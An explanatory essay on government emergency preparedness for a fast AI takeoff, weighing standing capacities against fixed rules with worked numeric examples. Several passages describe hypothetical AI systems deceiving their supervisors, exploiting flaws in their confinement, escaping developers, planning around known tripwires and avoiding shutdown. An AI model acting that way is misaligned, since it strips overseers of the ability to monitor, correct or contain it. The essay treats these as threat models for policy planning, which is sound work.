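# Preparing capacities instead of decisions for a fast AI takeoff

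## What does it mean to prepare capacities instead of decisions?

Preparing capacities instead of decisions is an approach to emergency planning for artificial intelligence (AI). A government builds up the means to respond to a dangerous development, such as trained staff, legal powers and lines of communication, but leaves open how it will use them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) describes this as preparing to regulate. The approach responds to the worry about a *fast takeoff*, in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far more capable within months, weeks or less. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which AI systems that can do AI research help build better systems, which then do the research faster still. Nobody knows whether the loop will run that fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which over 100 experts helped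 prepare, finds it plausible that progress up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically.

### One emergency, two governments

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which a company's new AI model speeds up its AI research about tenfold, compared with two- or threefold for the previous generation. Tests suggest that the model can find unknown security flaws in the software that confines it, and that it will soon be able to deceive the scientists who supervise it. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but management refuses because a less careful competitor may be close behind. Some employees want to tell the government but don't know whom to contact. The model surpasses the best human scientists within a few days to a few months, and the company loses control of it.

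Two hypothetical governments face this. The first committed itself two years earlier by passing a statute that forbids a company to release any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power until an agency has tested it. On the day, the statute doesn't help, because the company is running the model in-house and has released nothing. The model may not even meet the statute's threshold, since developers can now improve a model's performance by spending more computing power while it answers instead of while it trains. Bengio and colleagues point out that this may undermine thresholds based on training. Officials can either apply a rule that has no effect or start developing a response from scratch.

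The second government has not chosen a measure. It has a dozen specialists on call, the power to order a temporary halt, and a 24-hour phone contact at each *frontier developer* (a company that trains the most capable AI models of the day). A worried employee gets through in the afternoon, and by evening the specialists are going over the test results with the company. They still have to decide whether to stop the model altogether or only bar it from AI research, and whether a halt would hand the lead to the careless competitor. Wasil and colleagues offer a list for the first 48 hours: halt the development of the dangerous system, secure its weights (the learned numbers that make up a model; anyone who copies them may be able to run it), and bring AI and security experts together. A government that already has this list would act faster than one that has to write it.

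This example favors the second government because it assumes that the drafters of the statute guessed wrong. If they had ordered developers to stop any model that speeds up research tenfold, the first government could have acted within the hour, while the second would still have been making phone calls.

Both governments work inside an *intervention window*, the period between the first usable sign of danger and the point after which people can no longer change the outcome. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a case in which an AI system has escaped its developer but still depends on computers and networks that people can identify, and has not yet set up a spare copy elsewhere. People can feasibly cut the system off during this short phase. If they no longer can later, the result is *loss of control* in the full sense, meaning that AI systems operate outside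 anyone's control and control is hard or impossible to regain.

To succeed, a government needs a *response time* shorter than the window. Response time runs from the first sign of danger until a measure takes effect, including *deliberation*, when those responsible weigh the options and choose. A *capacity* is a standing means of responding (people, powers, channels, routines) that does not fix what the response will be. A *fixed response* is a measure that a government chooses before the event and carries out when a stated condition is met.

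### From standing capacity to automatic measure

Capacities and fixed responses lie on a scale, with several useful positions between them.

| Position | What exists before the emergency | What people still have to choose during it |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | Ordinary institutions | Everything, including who is in charge |
| Standing capacity | Staff, powers, channels, routines | The measure, its target and its timing |
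| Menu of worked-out options | The same, plus several drafted measures with their drawbacks | Which measure to take, and when |
| Conditional rule | One measure tied to a stated condition | Whether the condition holds |
| Automatic measure | A mechanism that acts when a reading crosses a limit | Nothing at first; later, whether to reset it |

Further down the table, more of the choosing happens before the emergency. The response gets faster, and more depends on whether somebody guessed right.

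The preparedness plans that Wasil and colleagues propose are mostly menus of options. They would include flowcharts, contact details for officials at AI companies and computing providers, and concrete guidance on the most important steps in particular situations, much like the guidebook that American emergency crews carry for chemical spills. But Wasil and colleagues also suggest "triggers" that would put a plan into action, which brings it close to a conditional rule. Practical proposals tend to cover more than one point on the scale.

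Conditional rules are common among AI companies, which call them "if-then commitments". A developer promises to apply a stated safeguard, such as tighter limits on access, if its models reach some dangerous ability. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, who add that the frameworks differ in how they define the thresholds and in what happens when one is crossed. Conditional rules are also slower than they look, because someone has to establish that the condition holds, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in the two. Even with the response agreed in advance, people can argue for a long time about whether the condition has been met, particularly when a company stands to lose money by the answer.

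At the far end of the scale, Gruetzemacher recommends "circuit breakers", modelled on the rules that halt stock trading in a rapid decline, the equipment that disconnects part of a power grid when its frequency leaves the normal range, and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. These all trigger before anyone investigates, and people can reset them quickly. He wants them for accidents, such as many AI systems reacting to one another faster than anyone can follow. For a system that is trying to escape control, he prefers a series of escalating, deliberate steps, each authorised at a higher level than the last. Such a system can adapt and plan around a tripwire whose location it knows.

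He is also wary of automatic measures where a false alarm would be disastrous. Shutting down power and production across a country could cut off medicine, food and water for enormous numbers of people, so he generally reserves that decision for the highest political authority. But he thinks an automatic measure with an extreme threshold may be useful when an incident has already crippled people's ability to respond.

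The comparison with markets and reactors is weak in one respect. Share indexes, grid frequencies and reactor temperatures are measured continuously, but there is no similar measurement for AI slipping out of control, and Gruetzemacher sets the problem of detection aside. Automatic measures are therefore most credible when they respond to something simple and measurable, such as the rate at which AI agents take actions inside one data centre, and least credible for the large, ambiguous events that worry governments most.

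A standing capacity is somewhat less neutral than its definition suggests, because designing one requires some guesses about the emergency, though looser ones than writing a rule requires. For example, a power to halt training does not let an official seize a copy of the weights, and a telephone line to five developers does not help if the trouble starts at a sixth.

### Two ways to lock in a bad outcome

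*Lock-in* is a state in which an early choice, or a failure to choose, has become too difficult or damaging for anyone to reverse. Committing early to the wrong rule is one way this happens. The statute in the example would have been hard to change because an agency would have been enforcing it, companies would have organised around it, and politicians would have staked their reputations on it.

Failing to act before the window closes also leads to lock-in. Wasil and colleagues give the example of a powerful model whose weights have been stolen or published. Nobody can "unrelease" them, and the government immediately loses most of its options. Gruetzemacher expects outcomes in which people cannot regain control at all to last indefinitely, although he does not think all of them end in catastrophe.

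These outcomes are not equally final, because a legislature can eventually repeal a bad law but nobody can recall a copied model. That seems to favour acting early, even with a clumsy rule, but the difference shrinks in a fast takeoff because the government needs to be able to change course inside the window. A law that takes a year to amend is effectively permanent in a three-week emergency. A wrong rule may even help close the window, if officials believe it has dealt with the danger and stop looking.

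Standing capacity protects fairly well against following the wrong rule, since it doesn't set any rule in advance. It is much less certain to prevent inaction, because a government with excellent staff, ample powers and all the contacts it needs can still deliberate until it is too late to act.

### Slow law and late evidence

One reason not to wait until the danger is clear before legislating is that law moves more slowly than technology, which scholars of technology law call the *pacing problem*. As a result, some technologies end up under obsolete rules or none at all. According to Bengio and colleagues, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Especially few bills get through in the United States, where Congress passed only 27 that became law in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's count.

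Under ordinary conditions this is a nuisance that later amendments can fix. But if the window lasts only weeks, any legal power that officials use must already be in law when it opens, unless a parliament passes emergency legislation within days.

The other part of the answer is the *evidence dilemma*. A government that waits for certain evidence of a danger may be too late to prepare for it, but one that acts on weak evidence may choose badly. Bengio and colleagues write that acting too early can entrench ineffective measures, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) quotes a stronger warning from the first edition of the same international report, that waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leap suddenly. That edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), applies the point to loss of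 control, a risk whose probability experts dispute. If the risk is real, dealing with it takes substantial advance work, including work on governments' ability to test and govern AI. If progress is extremely rapid and AI systems commonly hide their real aims from their developers, waiting for a clear sign might not leave time for that work. The same passage also notes that preparation has costs and that the risk may never materialise.

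Developers face this dilemma too. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) acknowledges that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but it rejects waiting for observations before acting where the harm could be severe. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work.) The company plans to address some risks now and defer others until there is more evidence about the abilities that would create them. It expects to foresee the deferred risks in time, as long as safety research accelerates alongside AI progress. That condition is most likely to fail in a fast takeoff.

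Preparing capacities eases the dilemma because it requires less evidence. Legislators can hire specialists if they think it plausible that some danger will call for them, whereas writing a good rule requires knowing roughly what the danger will look like and which measure stops it. If they are wrong about the need for specialists, they have wasted salaries. This argument is stronger for staff and telephones than for legal powers, which a government can misuse before they are needed.

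Five capacities recur in the proposals:

- Staff are the people, inside government or on call from outside it, who can understand an AI emergency and advise on it.
- Legal powers allow officials to order something, such as a halt or an inspection, without first asking a legislature.
- Information channels carry warnings and technical facts between developers, their employees and the government departments that need them.
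- *Incident-reporting duties* oblige AI developers by law to tell an authority about specified events within a set time.
- Crisis hotlines connect governments with one another, so that a rival state does not have to guess what is happening (the staffed tip line that Wasil and colleagues call a hotline is an information channel in this sense).

### The time it takes to choose

All five can plausibly save time before deliberation, while officials find the right person and learn what has happened, or after it, while they get a lawful order carried out. Deliberation itself is harder to speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, illustrates this by running the years from 1925 to 2025 at ten times their real speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer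 the Soviet ultimatum. People still think at their normal speed, so it is as if they were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's recollection, and we can't test it. The White House in 1962 had plenty of advisers and military power, but by his account it still needed days to decide.

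Some events would leave no time for deliberation, however well people had prepared. Gruetzemacher allows that certain kinds of loss of control could unfold faster than human decision cycles. In those cases, only a measure fixed beforehand can help. When there are days or weeks to respond, it is unclear whether preparation would speed up the decision. Specialists who have rehearsed a similar case might settle a real one in an hour. They might equally see more ways for each option to go wrong and argue longer than amateurs would. The case for preparing capacities therefore depends on whether preparation shortens deliberation itself or only the delays around it.

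## Why might keeping options open avoid lock-in?

A government that delays a decision gives up an early start so that it can make a better-informed choice later. Winter and Bullock, legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI, make the fullest case that this trade is worth making for AI. In their April 2026 essay, they ask governments to prepare while holding off on heavy regulation.

The case rests on four assumptions:

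1. There is a real chance that *transformative AI* arrives within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody can say with confidence what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and dangers they will bring, or which policies would handle them best.
3. A technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will end up under some government oversight.
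4. Building the institutions for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

Winter and Bullock leave the defence of the ten-year estimate to others. Their argument depends mostly on the claim that preparation takes years, because a government that could hire experts and set up secure testing in a month would lose little by waiting. Their main evidence is that American and European agencies struggle to hire, since private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude and recruitment is slow. This is reasonable evidence that building up staff takes years. They give no figures for how long it takes to design legal authorities or set up information sharing, though years seems a fair guess for anything that needs a statute.

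Most of the proposed measures would help governments learn more. Developers would report safety test results to a federal agency, publish their safety policies and eventually submit to audits. Employees who warned an agency about a serious danger would have legal protection even if their employer had broken no law. Governments would test models themselves, share findings between agencies and with close allies, and set security standards to help developers protect their model weights from theft. They would also hire more experts than their current work requires, and perhaps keep a reserve of outside specialists for emergencies. Legislators would let an agency write and update the definition of which models a law covers.

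Deregulation can cause lock-in too, so the list includes something for governments not to do. In 2025 Congress considered a bill that would have banned enforcement of nearly all state AI laws for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. The ban's supporters shortened it to five years and let states opt out, but the Senate still voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. Winter and Bullock object that Congress passes so few laws that it would have been unlikely to repeal the ban or pass federal rules.

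The word "radical" refers to how much they would spend. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money for a given measure, because a 5% chance of improving such a large transition would repay the cost many times over. This resembles the argument that even a tiny risk of extinction outweighs any ordinary benefit. They doubt that argument when others use it to justify restricting AI. Their version is somewhat safer, since a wasted salary does little harm and a mistaken ban could do a lot. But it only shows that money shouldn't be the obstacle, not which measures have even a 5% chance of helping.

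Much of this was already in "AI Emergency Preparedness", a 2024 paper by Wasil and colleagues. They recommended regular government interviews with developers' employees, inspectors stationed inside AI companies, a dedicated emergency unit, drills and a clearer division of responsibility between agencies. They arrived at these recommendations by looking for gaps in the federal government's ability to detect and respond to three emergencies: a system escaping control, a foreign actor stealing a model's weights, and users getting a public model to help them make biological weapons.

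Planning from particular emergencies gives more concrete requirements than planning from general uncertainty, but the choice of emergencies can skew the result. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that 12 of the 15 scenarios the United States once used for national emergency planning were about terrorism. The resulting list of capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism.

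### Markets, precaution and prediction

Libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer would limit government to enforcing existing laws and encouraging voluntary standards. Winter and Bullock share some of their distrust of regulators, and think overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by prolonging air pollution from other fuels. But they expect the military importance of transformative AI to rule out a hands-off policy, just as nobody wants to let private buyers acquire nuclear weapons freely. Officials will then intervene whether or not they have prepared, and unprepared officials are likelier to act clumsily or with needless harshness. This is a good reply to people who expect transformative AI and still want no regulation, but it doesn't answer those who think AI will remain an ordinary technology. Winter and Bullock suspect that most supporters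 of the market view tacitly believe it will.

Strict precaution forbids an activity until the people who want to do it can prove that it is safe. Winter and Bullock reject it because it ignores the harm that regulation itself can do. They do not object to the milder European version, which weighs the downsides of acting against those of not acting. They rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run, which they admit is almost as rough as the precautionary one. Their rule also draws only on societies that survived their technologies, so a good record so far is weak evidence about a technology that could destroy society.

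*Anticipatory governance* means predicting where a technology is going and passing suitable rules in advance. Winter and Bullock object that governments have been terrible at such predictions. Their example is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost at once. They think the hands-off policy toward the early internet has held up better. These two cases illustrate their argument but are too few to prove it, and someone who blames the hands-off policy for later harms online would not consider it a success.

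### The hundred-million-dollar threshold

SB 1047 is a more recent example of a rule that became outdated. California's legislature passed the bill in the summer of 2024, but the governor vetoed it. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, then one of the best reasoning models. According to Winter and Bullock, DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model. On those numbers, a leading model would have fallen far below the threshold within months, and legislators would have needed a new bill to lower it.

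The $6 million figure covers only one training run. It leaves out the earlier experiments, the failed attempts, the staff, the purchase of chips and the further training that turned the base model into R1, so a company starting from nothing could not necessarily build such a model for $6 million. Whether the figure is evidence that the threshold would have failed depends on which costs counted under the bill. If only computing power for training counted, the figure is roughly the right one to compare with the threshold, once the cost of the further training is added. If development costs counted more widely, R1 may have come much closer to the threshold.

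Even without the example of DeepSeek, any fixed amount of computing power or money goes out of date, and estimates differ only on how quickly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026, Machine Intelligence Research Institute) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If chip prices stayed the same, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $33 million a year later at the slowest estimated rate and less than $2 million at the fastest.

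But the fixed amount probably had a purpose. An earlier version of SB 1047 left more of the definition to a regulator, and Winter and Bullock think legislators added the dollar figure to reassure startups that the law would never apply to them. An agency that can change the figure can't offer the same reassurance. It also has to notice that the figure is out of date and follow its own procedure to change it. This is much faster than passing a bill but may still take longer than an intervention window of a few weeks.

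Flexible laws also have fixed parts. The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator wide discretion over which models count as posing systemic risk, but the choice to regulate models instead of the companies that make them is fixed in the law. As a result, it is often unclear whether a company that modifies an existing model has made a new one and so takes on all the duties that come with it.

### What waiting is worth

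Economists worked out the value of keeping a choice open in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper that year, studied decisions such as whether to develop a piece of wilderness when nobody yet knows what it will be worth. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it later, but development can't be undone. If the owner may learn more in the meantime, preserving the land has an extra value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. This is called *quasi-option value*, and it is the kind of option value that matters here. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, but not risk aversion, so even a decision-maker who cares only about average outcomes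 should take it into account.

Waiting isn't always right. The original results covered all-or-nothing choices and simple forms of benefit. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* extends them to more cases, but finds that they fail when people strongly prefer steady benefits over time.

A more important limit for AI is that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whatever the owner decides, as Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*. A government learns little about AI companies' unreleased models unless it tests them or makes the companies report on them, which is a reason to build those capacities early. Some of the most useful evidence about dangerous systems may also come only from building them, in which case waiting for that evidence adds to the danger.

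As an invented example, suppose that advanced AI is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and that a government can adopt strict or light rules. The table gives the value of each outcome in arbitrary units.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is harmless |
|---|---:|---:|
| Strict rules | 100 | −60 |
| Light rules | −100 | 40 |

Adopting strict rules now and keeping them is worth 20 on average, halfway between 100 and −60. Keeping light rules permanently is worth −30.

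The government can also wait, which means keeping light rules until it learns whether AI is dangerous and then choosing. If AI is harmless, it keeps the light rules and gets 40. If AI is dangerous, it switches to strict rules and gets 100, unless the window closes before anyone acts, in which case it gets −100. Call the chance of being too late *q*. The dangerous case is then worth 100 × (1 − *q*) − 100 × *q*, or 100 − 200*q*. Averaging this with the 40 from the harmless case gives the value of waiting:

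70 − 100*q*

A government that is never late gets 70 by waiting, compared with 20 from strict rules now. If *q* is 0.6, waiting is worth only 10, and the government should adopt strict rules at once, even though there is a 50% chance that it doesn't need them. Waiting and adopting strict rules now are worth the same when *q* is 0.5.

Now suppose the government can spend 5 units on capacity that cuts *q* from 0.6 to 0.2. Waiting was the worse choice without this capacity, but with it, waiting is worth 70 − 20 − 5 = 45, more than twice as much as deciding now.

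The result depends on how much the capacity lowers *q*. If the same 5 units cut *q* only to 0.5, waiting is worth 15, which is better than waiting unprepared but worse than strict rules now. A government could therefore make progress on preparedness and still choose the wrong policy by waiting.

Mengesha and colleagues rated how useful various government capabilities would be across a range of AI crises. In some of their loss-of-control scenarios, they judged 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated to be indispensable, meaning that the response would fail if any one of them were missing. If that is right, *q* doesn't fall steadily as a government spends more, and may stay high until the last of these capabilities is in place. They also found that general capabilities, such as mobilising institutions, helped in many scenarios but rarely settled the outcome. The ability to contain an AI system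 already in use was decisive far more often. This was a small pilot in which the research team itself rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. The team doesn't put much weight on the numbers.

The finding is awkward for Winter and Bullock because their list is strongest on general capabilities. They left out a large expansion of emergency powers because they feared governments would abuse them. Their measures would therefore do more to help a government learn of a danger in time than to help it stop the danger.

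### When waiting stops paying

In the example, the government eventually learns the truth, though perhaps too late. Barnett doubts that governments will get a clear warning. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before a company trains a model what it will be able to do, and he thinks people may recognise a point of no return only after passing it. A government that never learns enough to change course keeps light rules for good, which in the example is worth −30.

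The case for waiting also depends on current policy leaving things roughly as they are. Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. He judges only four reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept international inspections. He considers five almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in algorithms and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, and ordinary training already leaves copies on many chips. Nobody has a reliable way to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. These are one researcher's judgements, but they suggest that a government can lose options while it believes it is preserving them.

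An option is also no use to a government that never exercises it. One reader of a short restatement by Bullock (2026) commented that building the capacity to act and deciding when to use it are separate problems, and that the second is harder. Winter and Bullock say regulation may become necessary once transformative AI is imminent and serious risks are appearing, but they don't say how officials would recognise that moment or who would settle a disagreement about it. In the example, *q* covers both governments that can't act and those that can't decide, and capacity may help only the first.

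The example also counts against strict rules by assuming that they stay in place even if AI turns out to be harmless. If there were an even chance that legislators would quickly replace them with light ones in that case, strict rules now would be worth 45, the same as waiting with the extra capacity. So the case for waiting depends on regulation being difficult to undo. It often is, even when an expiry date makes a law easier to end. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* gives the example of the USA Patriot Act of 2001, an anti-terrorism law that was due to expire in 2005 but that Congress extended several times.

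### The case for a moratorium now

Some people conclude that the only safe policy is to stop developing more advanced AI immediately, because if nobody can see the point of no return, any new model might cross it. The theory of option value can be read as supporting them, since keeping options open in the wilderness case means stopping construction, and the counterpart for AI would be a moratorium. Supporters of a moratorium worry most about AI that nobody can undo, whereas Winter and Bullock worry most about irreversible regulation. Both may be right, in which case it matters how bad each mistake would be.

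In the example, if the loss from being too late were 1,000 instead of 100, waiting with the extra capacity would be worth −45, and the capacity would have to lower *q* to about 8% before waiting beat strict rules now. With the original values, strict rules now are better than even prepared waiting for anyone who puts the chance of danger above about 68%. People who accept this reasoning can therefore still disagree about a moratorium because they estimate the numbers differently.

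Winter and Bullock reply that restricting AI in democracies might not make a catastrophe less likely, since research would continue in authoritarian states. This is a serious problem for a moratorium in one country, but less so for an international moratorium with inspections, which Barnett thinks lasting restraint would require. They also argue that powerful AI might prevent catastrophes such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. That is true, but a moratorium would delay this benefit, while losing control of AI could permanently prevent it, so this argument is strongest for catastrophes that might happen during the delay.

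Their last reply is that an international treaty banning frontier development has no realistic chance of becoming law soon, so people who want one should support preparation in the meantime. Bullock accepts that the approach doesn't go far enough for anyone confident that the benefits of strict rules outweigh the drawbacks, but thinks such people should still prefer it to the status quo. This argument gives supporters of a moratorium a practical reason to cooperate, though it doesn't show that waiting is safe. Barnett's analysis supports the argument, since he finds that governments would need largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI as to halt it. The danger is that legislators pass a reporting law, consider the problem solved and lose interest in anything stronger.

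Barnett takes a position between the two. In his paper, he asks governments to track AI chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing and start talks between the United States and China, but he doesn't ask for a halt now. Some of these steps can't wait, because agreements and inspections get harder as the chips spread. Winter and Bullock mostly want to improve the government's own abilities, while Barnett wants to preserve the conditions in which those abilities would still be useful.

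### How much the measures burden developers

Winter and Bullock claim that their measures would have a negligible effect on innovation. Their best evidence is a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden and later abandoned. They estimate the rule would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. When the department asked for comments, none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to change what they would report and how often.

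Clark, in *Import AI 456*, agrees with all of the essay's recommendations, though he thinks a determined government could turn modest powers into more forceful ones. He co-founded Anthropic, which would have to comply, so his agreement is some further evidence that the burden is small, at least for a large developer with a legal department. It's weaker evidence that the measures would work, since companies have little reason to oppose rules that don't restrain them.

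The claim is most convincing for hiring, government testing and whistleblower protection, where taxpayers bear most of the cost. It is less convincing for other items on the list. Winter and Bullock say that audits are somewhat more burdensome than reports and that publishing too much could expose trade secrets. They would keep security standards voluntary, but they also suggest making them a condition of federal contracts, and companies that depend on those contracts would have little choice but to follow them. They usually add that the burden is small if the rules are well designed, but that depends partly on how future officials behave.

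Measures meant for a fast takeoff tend to be more burdensome. Wasil and colleagues want inspectors inside companies with privileged access to sensitive information. Barnett would put always-on location tracking in new AI chips and restrict direct purchases by small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. He calls the costs relatively small, but they probably wouldn't be small for a startup that wanted its own hardware.

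Still, preparation could be worthwhile even if it places a real burden on developers. In the worked example, waiting is better than strict rules now as long as the capacity that cuts *q* to 0.2 costs less than 30 units, six times the original cost. This depends on the capacity shortening the government's response as much as the example assumes.

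## How much of a government's response time can preparation remove?

Response time is made up of several different jobs, and preparation speeds up some of them much more than others. A government has to get through six stages:

1. Detecting and reporting: someone notices a sign of danger and tells the government.
2. Assessing: specialists work out what has happened and how bad it could get.
3. Convening: the officials who can decide get together.
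4. Establishing legal authority: lawyers find a power that covers the case, or legislators pass one.
5. Choosing: officials deliberate and settle on a measure.
6. Carrying out: the order reaches the company or data centre and takes effect.

Published frameworks for loss-of-control emergencies have fewer steps. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) from the research organisation RAND, discusses detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. Gruetzemacher lists detection, verification, response and recovery, which closely follow standard American guidance on computer-security incidents. He splits response into containing the AI system and then neutralising it, because a system that is only contained may start up again when officials restore power or networks.

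Neither list has a separate step for deciding what to do. That omission makes sense in computer security, where a technician can often disconnect an infected machine without asking anyone. But a government that may have to shut down a major company or a power grid could spend much of its response time on the decision.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, classify outcomes instead of steps. A *deviation* does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, while *strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. The classes depend on how many people an event affects, how badly, and how hard it is to interrupt. Specialists could use the same criteria to assess an emergency. But Stix and colleagues do not explain how to tell which deviations are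 early signs of something worse, and officials would most need to know that in the first few days.

### Which capacities help at which stage

Incident-reporting duties and information channels mainly shorten the first stage. Somani and colleagues write that detection currently relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. If developers must report only confirmed harm, governments may still learn of an incident too late. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that some events, such as the theft of a model's weights, should trigger escalation before anyone has confirmed harm. They propose this for cases where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the damage.

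They also drew up eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and tested them on ten cases. Five cases qualified for escalation, two for a milder alert and three for neither. The one loss-of-control case, which involved an autonomous agent, qualified only for an alert. An alert may have been enough for that case, and ten cases are a small test, but officials can evidently receive a warning without it triggering a response.

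Trained staff do most to shorten assessment, and an agreed scale would help them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, adapts one from the warning methods of intelligence agencies. It runs from level 0 (normal operation) to level 5 (control has broken down and corrective measures don't work). The signs of level 4 include evidence that AI systems are strategically hiding what they do, and a single case that combines at least three warning behaviours, such as deception and attempts to avoid shutdown. Officials could use the scale to describe an emergency quickly, but they would still have to agree on which level calls for action. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

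Staff with an up-to-date call list can bring officials together faster, and crisis hotlines do the same between governments. It also helps if officials have already agreed that an AI incident can count as a national emergency. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Chatham House points out that some international organisations could activate their own crisis protocols without waiting for states to reach a consensus.

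Legal powers prepared in advance shorten the fourth stage, carrying out a decision. That stage takes several capacities: a power to compel the company, a channel to reach it and staff who know which data centre to call. None of the five capacities directly speeds up choosing unless officials have worked out some of the choices beforehand. RAND has run exercises that simulate a meeting of senior US national security officials who must recommend a response to an AI crisis. The participants receive a scenario at the start, so they practise choosing more than the earlier stages.

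The stages of a response, such as assessing the threat and deciding what to do, can also take longer as the danger grows. In Gruetzemacher's mildest class of incident, the developer can stop the trouble without outside help, so the government may not need to convene or find legal authority to act. At the other extreme, shutting down electricity or production across a wide area requires very high confidence that the threat is real, and he admits that officials may not reach it quickly.

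### A 30-day response cut to 10 days

An example with invented numbers shows how the stages add up. Incidents in 2026 have begun to provide real numbers for the first stage.

| Stage | Capacities that mainly help | Unprepared (days) | Prepared (days) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Detecting and reporting | Reporting duties, information channels | 10 | 1 |
| Assessing | Staff | 6 | 2 |
| Convening | Staff, crisis hotlines | 2 | 0.5 |
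| Establishing legal authority | Legal powers | 4 | 0.5 |
| Choosing | None directly | 5 | 5 |
| Carrying out | Staff, legal powers, information channels | 3 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **30** | **10** |

Preparation makes the five stages other than choosing five times as fast, cutting them from 25 days to 5. Choosing still takes 5 days, so the whole response falls from 30 days to 10, which is only three times as fast. Even if preparation cut the other stages to zero, the response would still take 5 days, so it could be at most six times as fast as before.

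Computer scientists call this *Amdahl's law*, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. If somebody makes a share *p* of a job *s* times as fast, the whole job takes this fraction of its original time:

(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

Here *p* is 25/30 and *s* is 5, which gives one third. However large *s* becomes, the result cannot fall below 1 − *p*, the part that nobody has sped up.

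Of the 20 days saved, 9 come from detecting and reporting and 4 from assessing. A government that prepared everything except detecting and reporting would still need 19 days, and one that prepared only its legal powers would need 26.5. These figures may understate the delay for a government without legal powers in place, because its legislature could refuse to grant them at all.

Deciding what to do takes up a sixth of a government's response time without preparation and half with it. Once a government has prepared, making that decision one day sooner saves as much time as eliminating both the convening step and the search for legal authority.

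Preparation determines whether the government acts in time only if the window lasts between 10 and 30 days. Even the prepared government is too late if the window is shorter than that. If it is longer, both governments act in time, but preparation may still be useful because it gives the prepared government 20 more days to gather evidence or correct a mistake.

In a 14-day window, the prepared government needs 5 days for everything except choosing, so it could spend up to 9 days on the choice, 4 more than in the table. But officials can use those extra days safely only if they know roughly when the window will close, which they probably won't.

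A government can also rush its decision. The prepared government can still act within a 7-day window if it decides in 2 days. The unprepared government can't act in time even in a 20-day window, however fast it decides, because its other stages take 25 days. So preparation at least lets a government act in time by deciding hastily, though this brings the added risks that Robert Kennedy saw in hasty decisions.

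### Overlapping stages and earlier warning

The table assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends. If assessing, convening and establishing legal authority all start as soon as the report arrives, they take only as long as the slowest of them. The unprepared response then takes 24 days and the prepared one 9. Overlap helps the unprepared government more because it has more work to overlap, so preparation saves 15 days instead of 20. An unprepared government might struggle to overlap these stages, though, if the same few people had to do all three jobs.

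Officials can also start choosing before the specialists have finished their assessment. If the prepared government begins to weigh its options as soon as it convenes, its response takes 7.5 days. If the assessment then shows that the officials have misunderstood the problem and must start again on day 3, they would still finish on day 9, no later than if they had waited. The greater danger is that they grow attached to an early favourite and don't start again when they should.

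Earlier detection can help in two ways. Faster reporting shortens the response to a sign someone has already noticed. Better monitoring may reveal a sign that nobody could have used before, which lengthens the window. For example, the prepared government needs 10 days to respond, so an 8-day window is too short. If new tests reveal the danger 5 days sooner, the window becomes 13 days and the government can respond with 3 days to spare.

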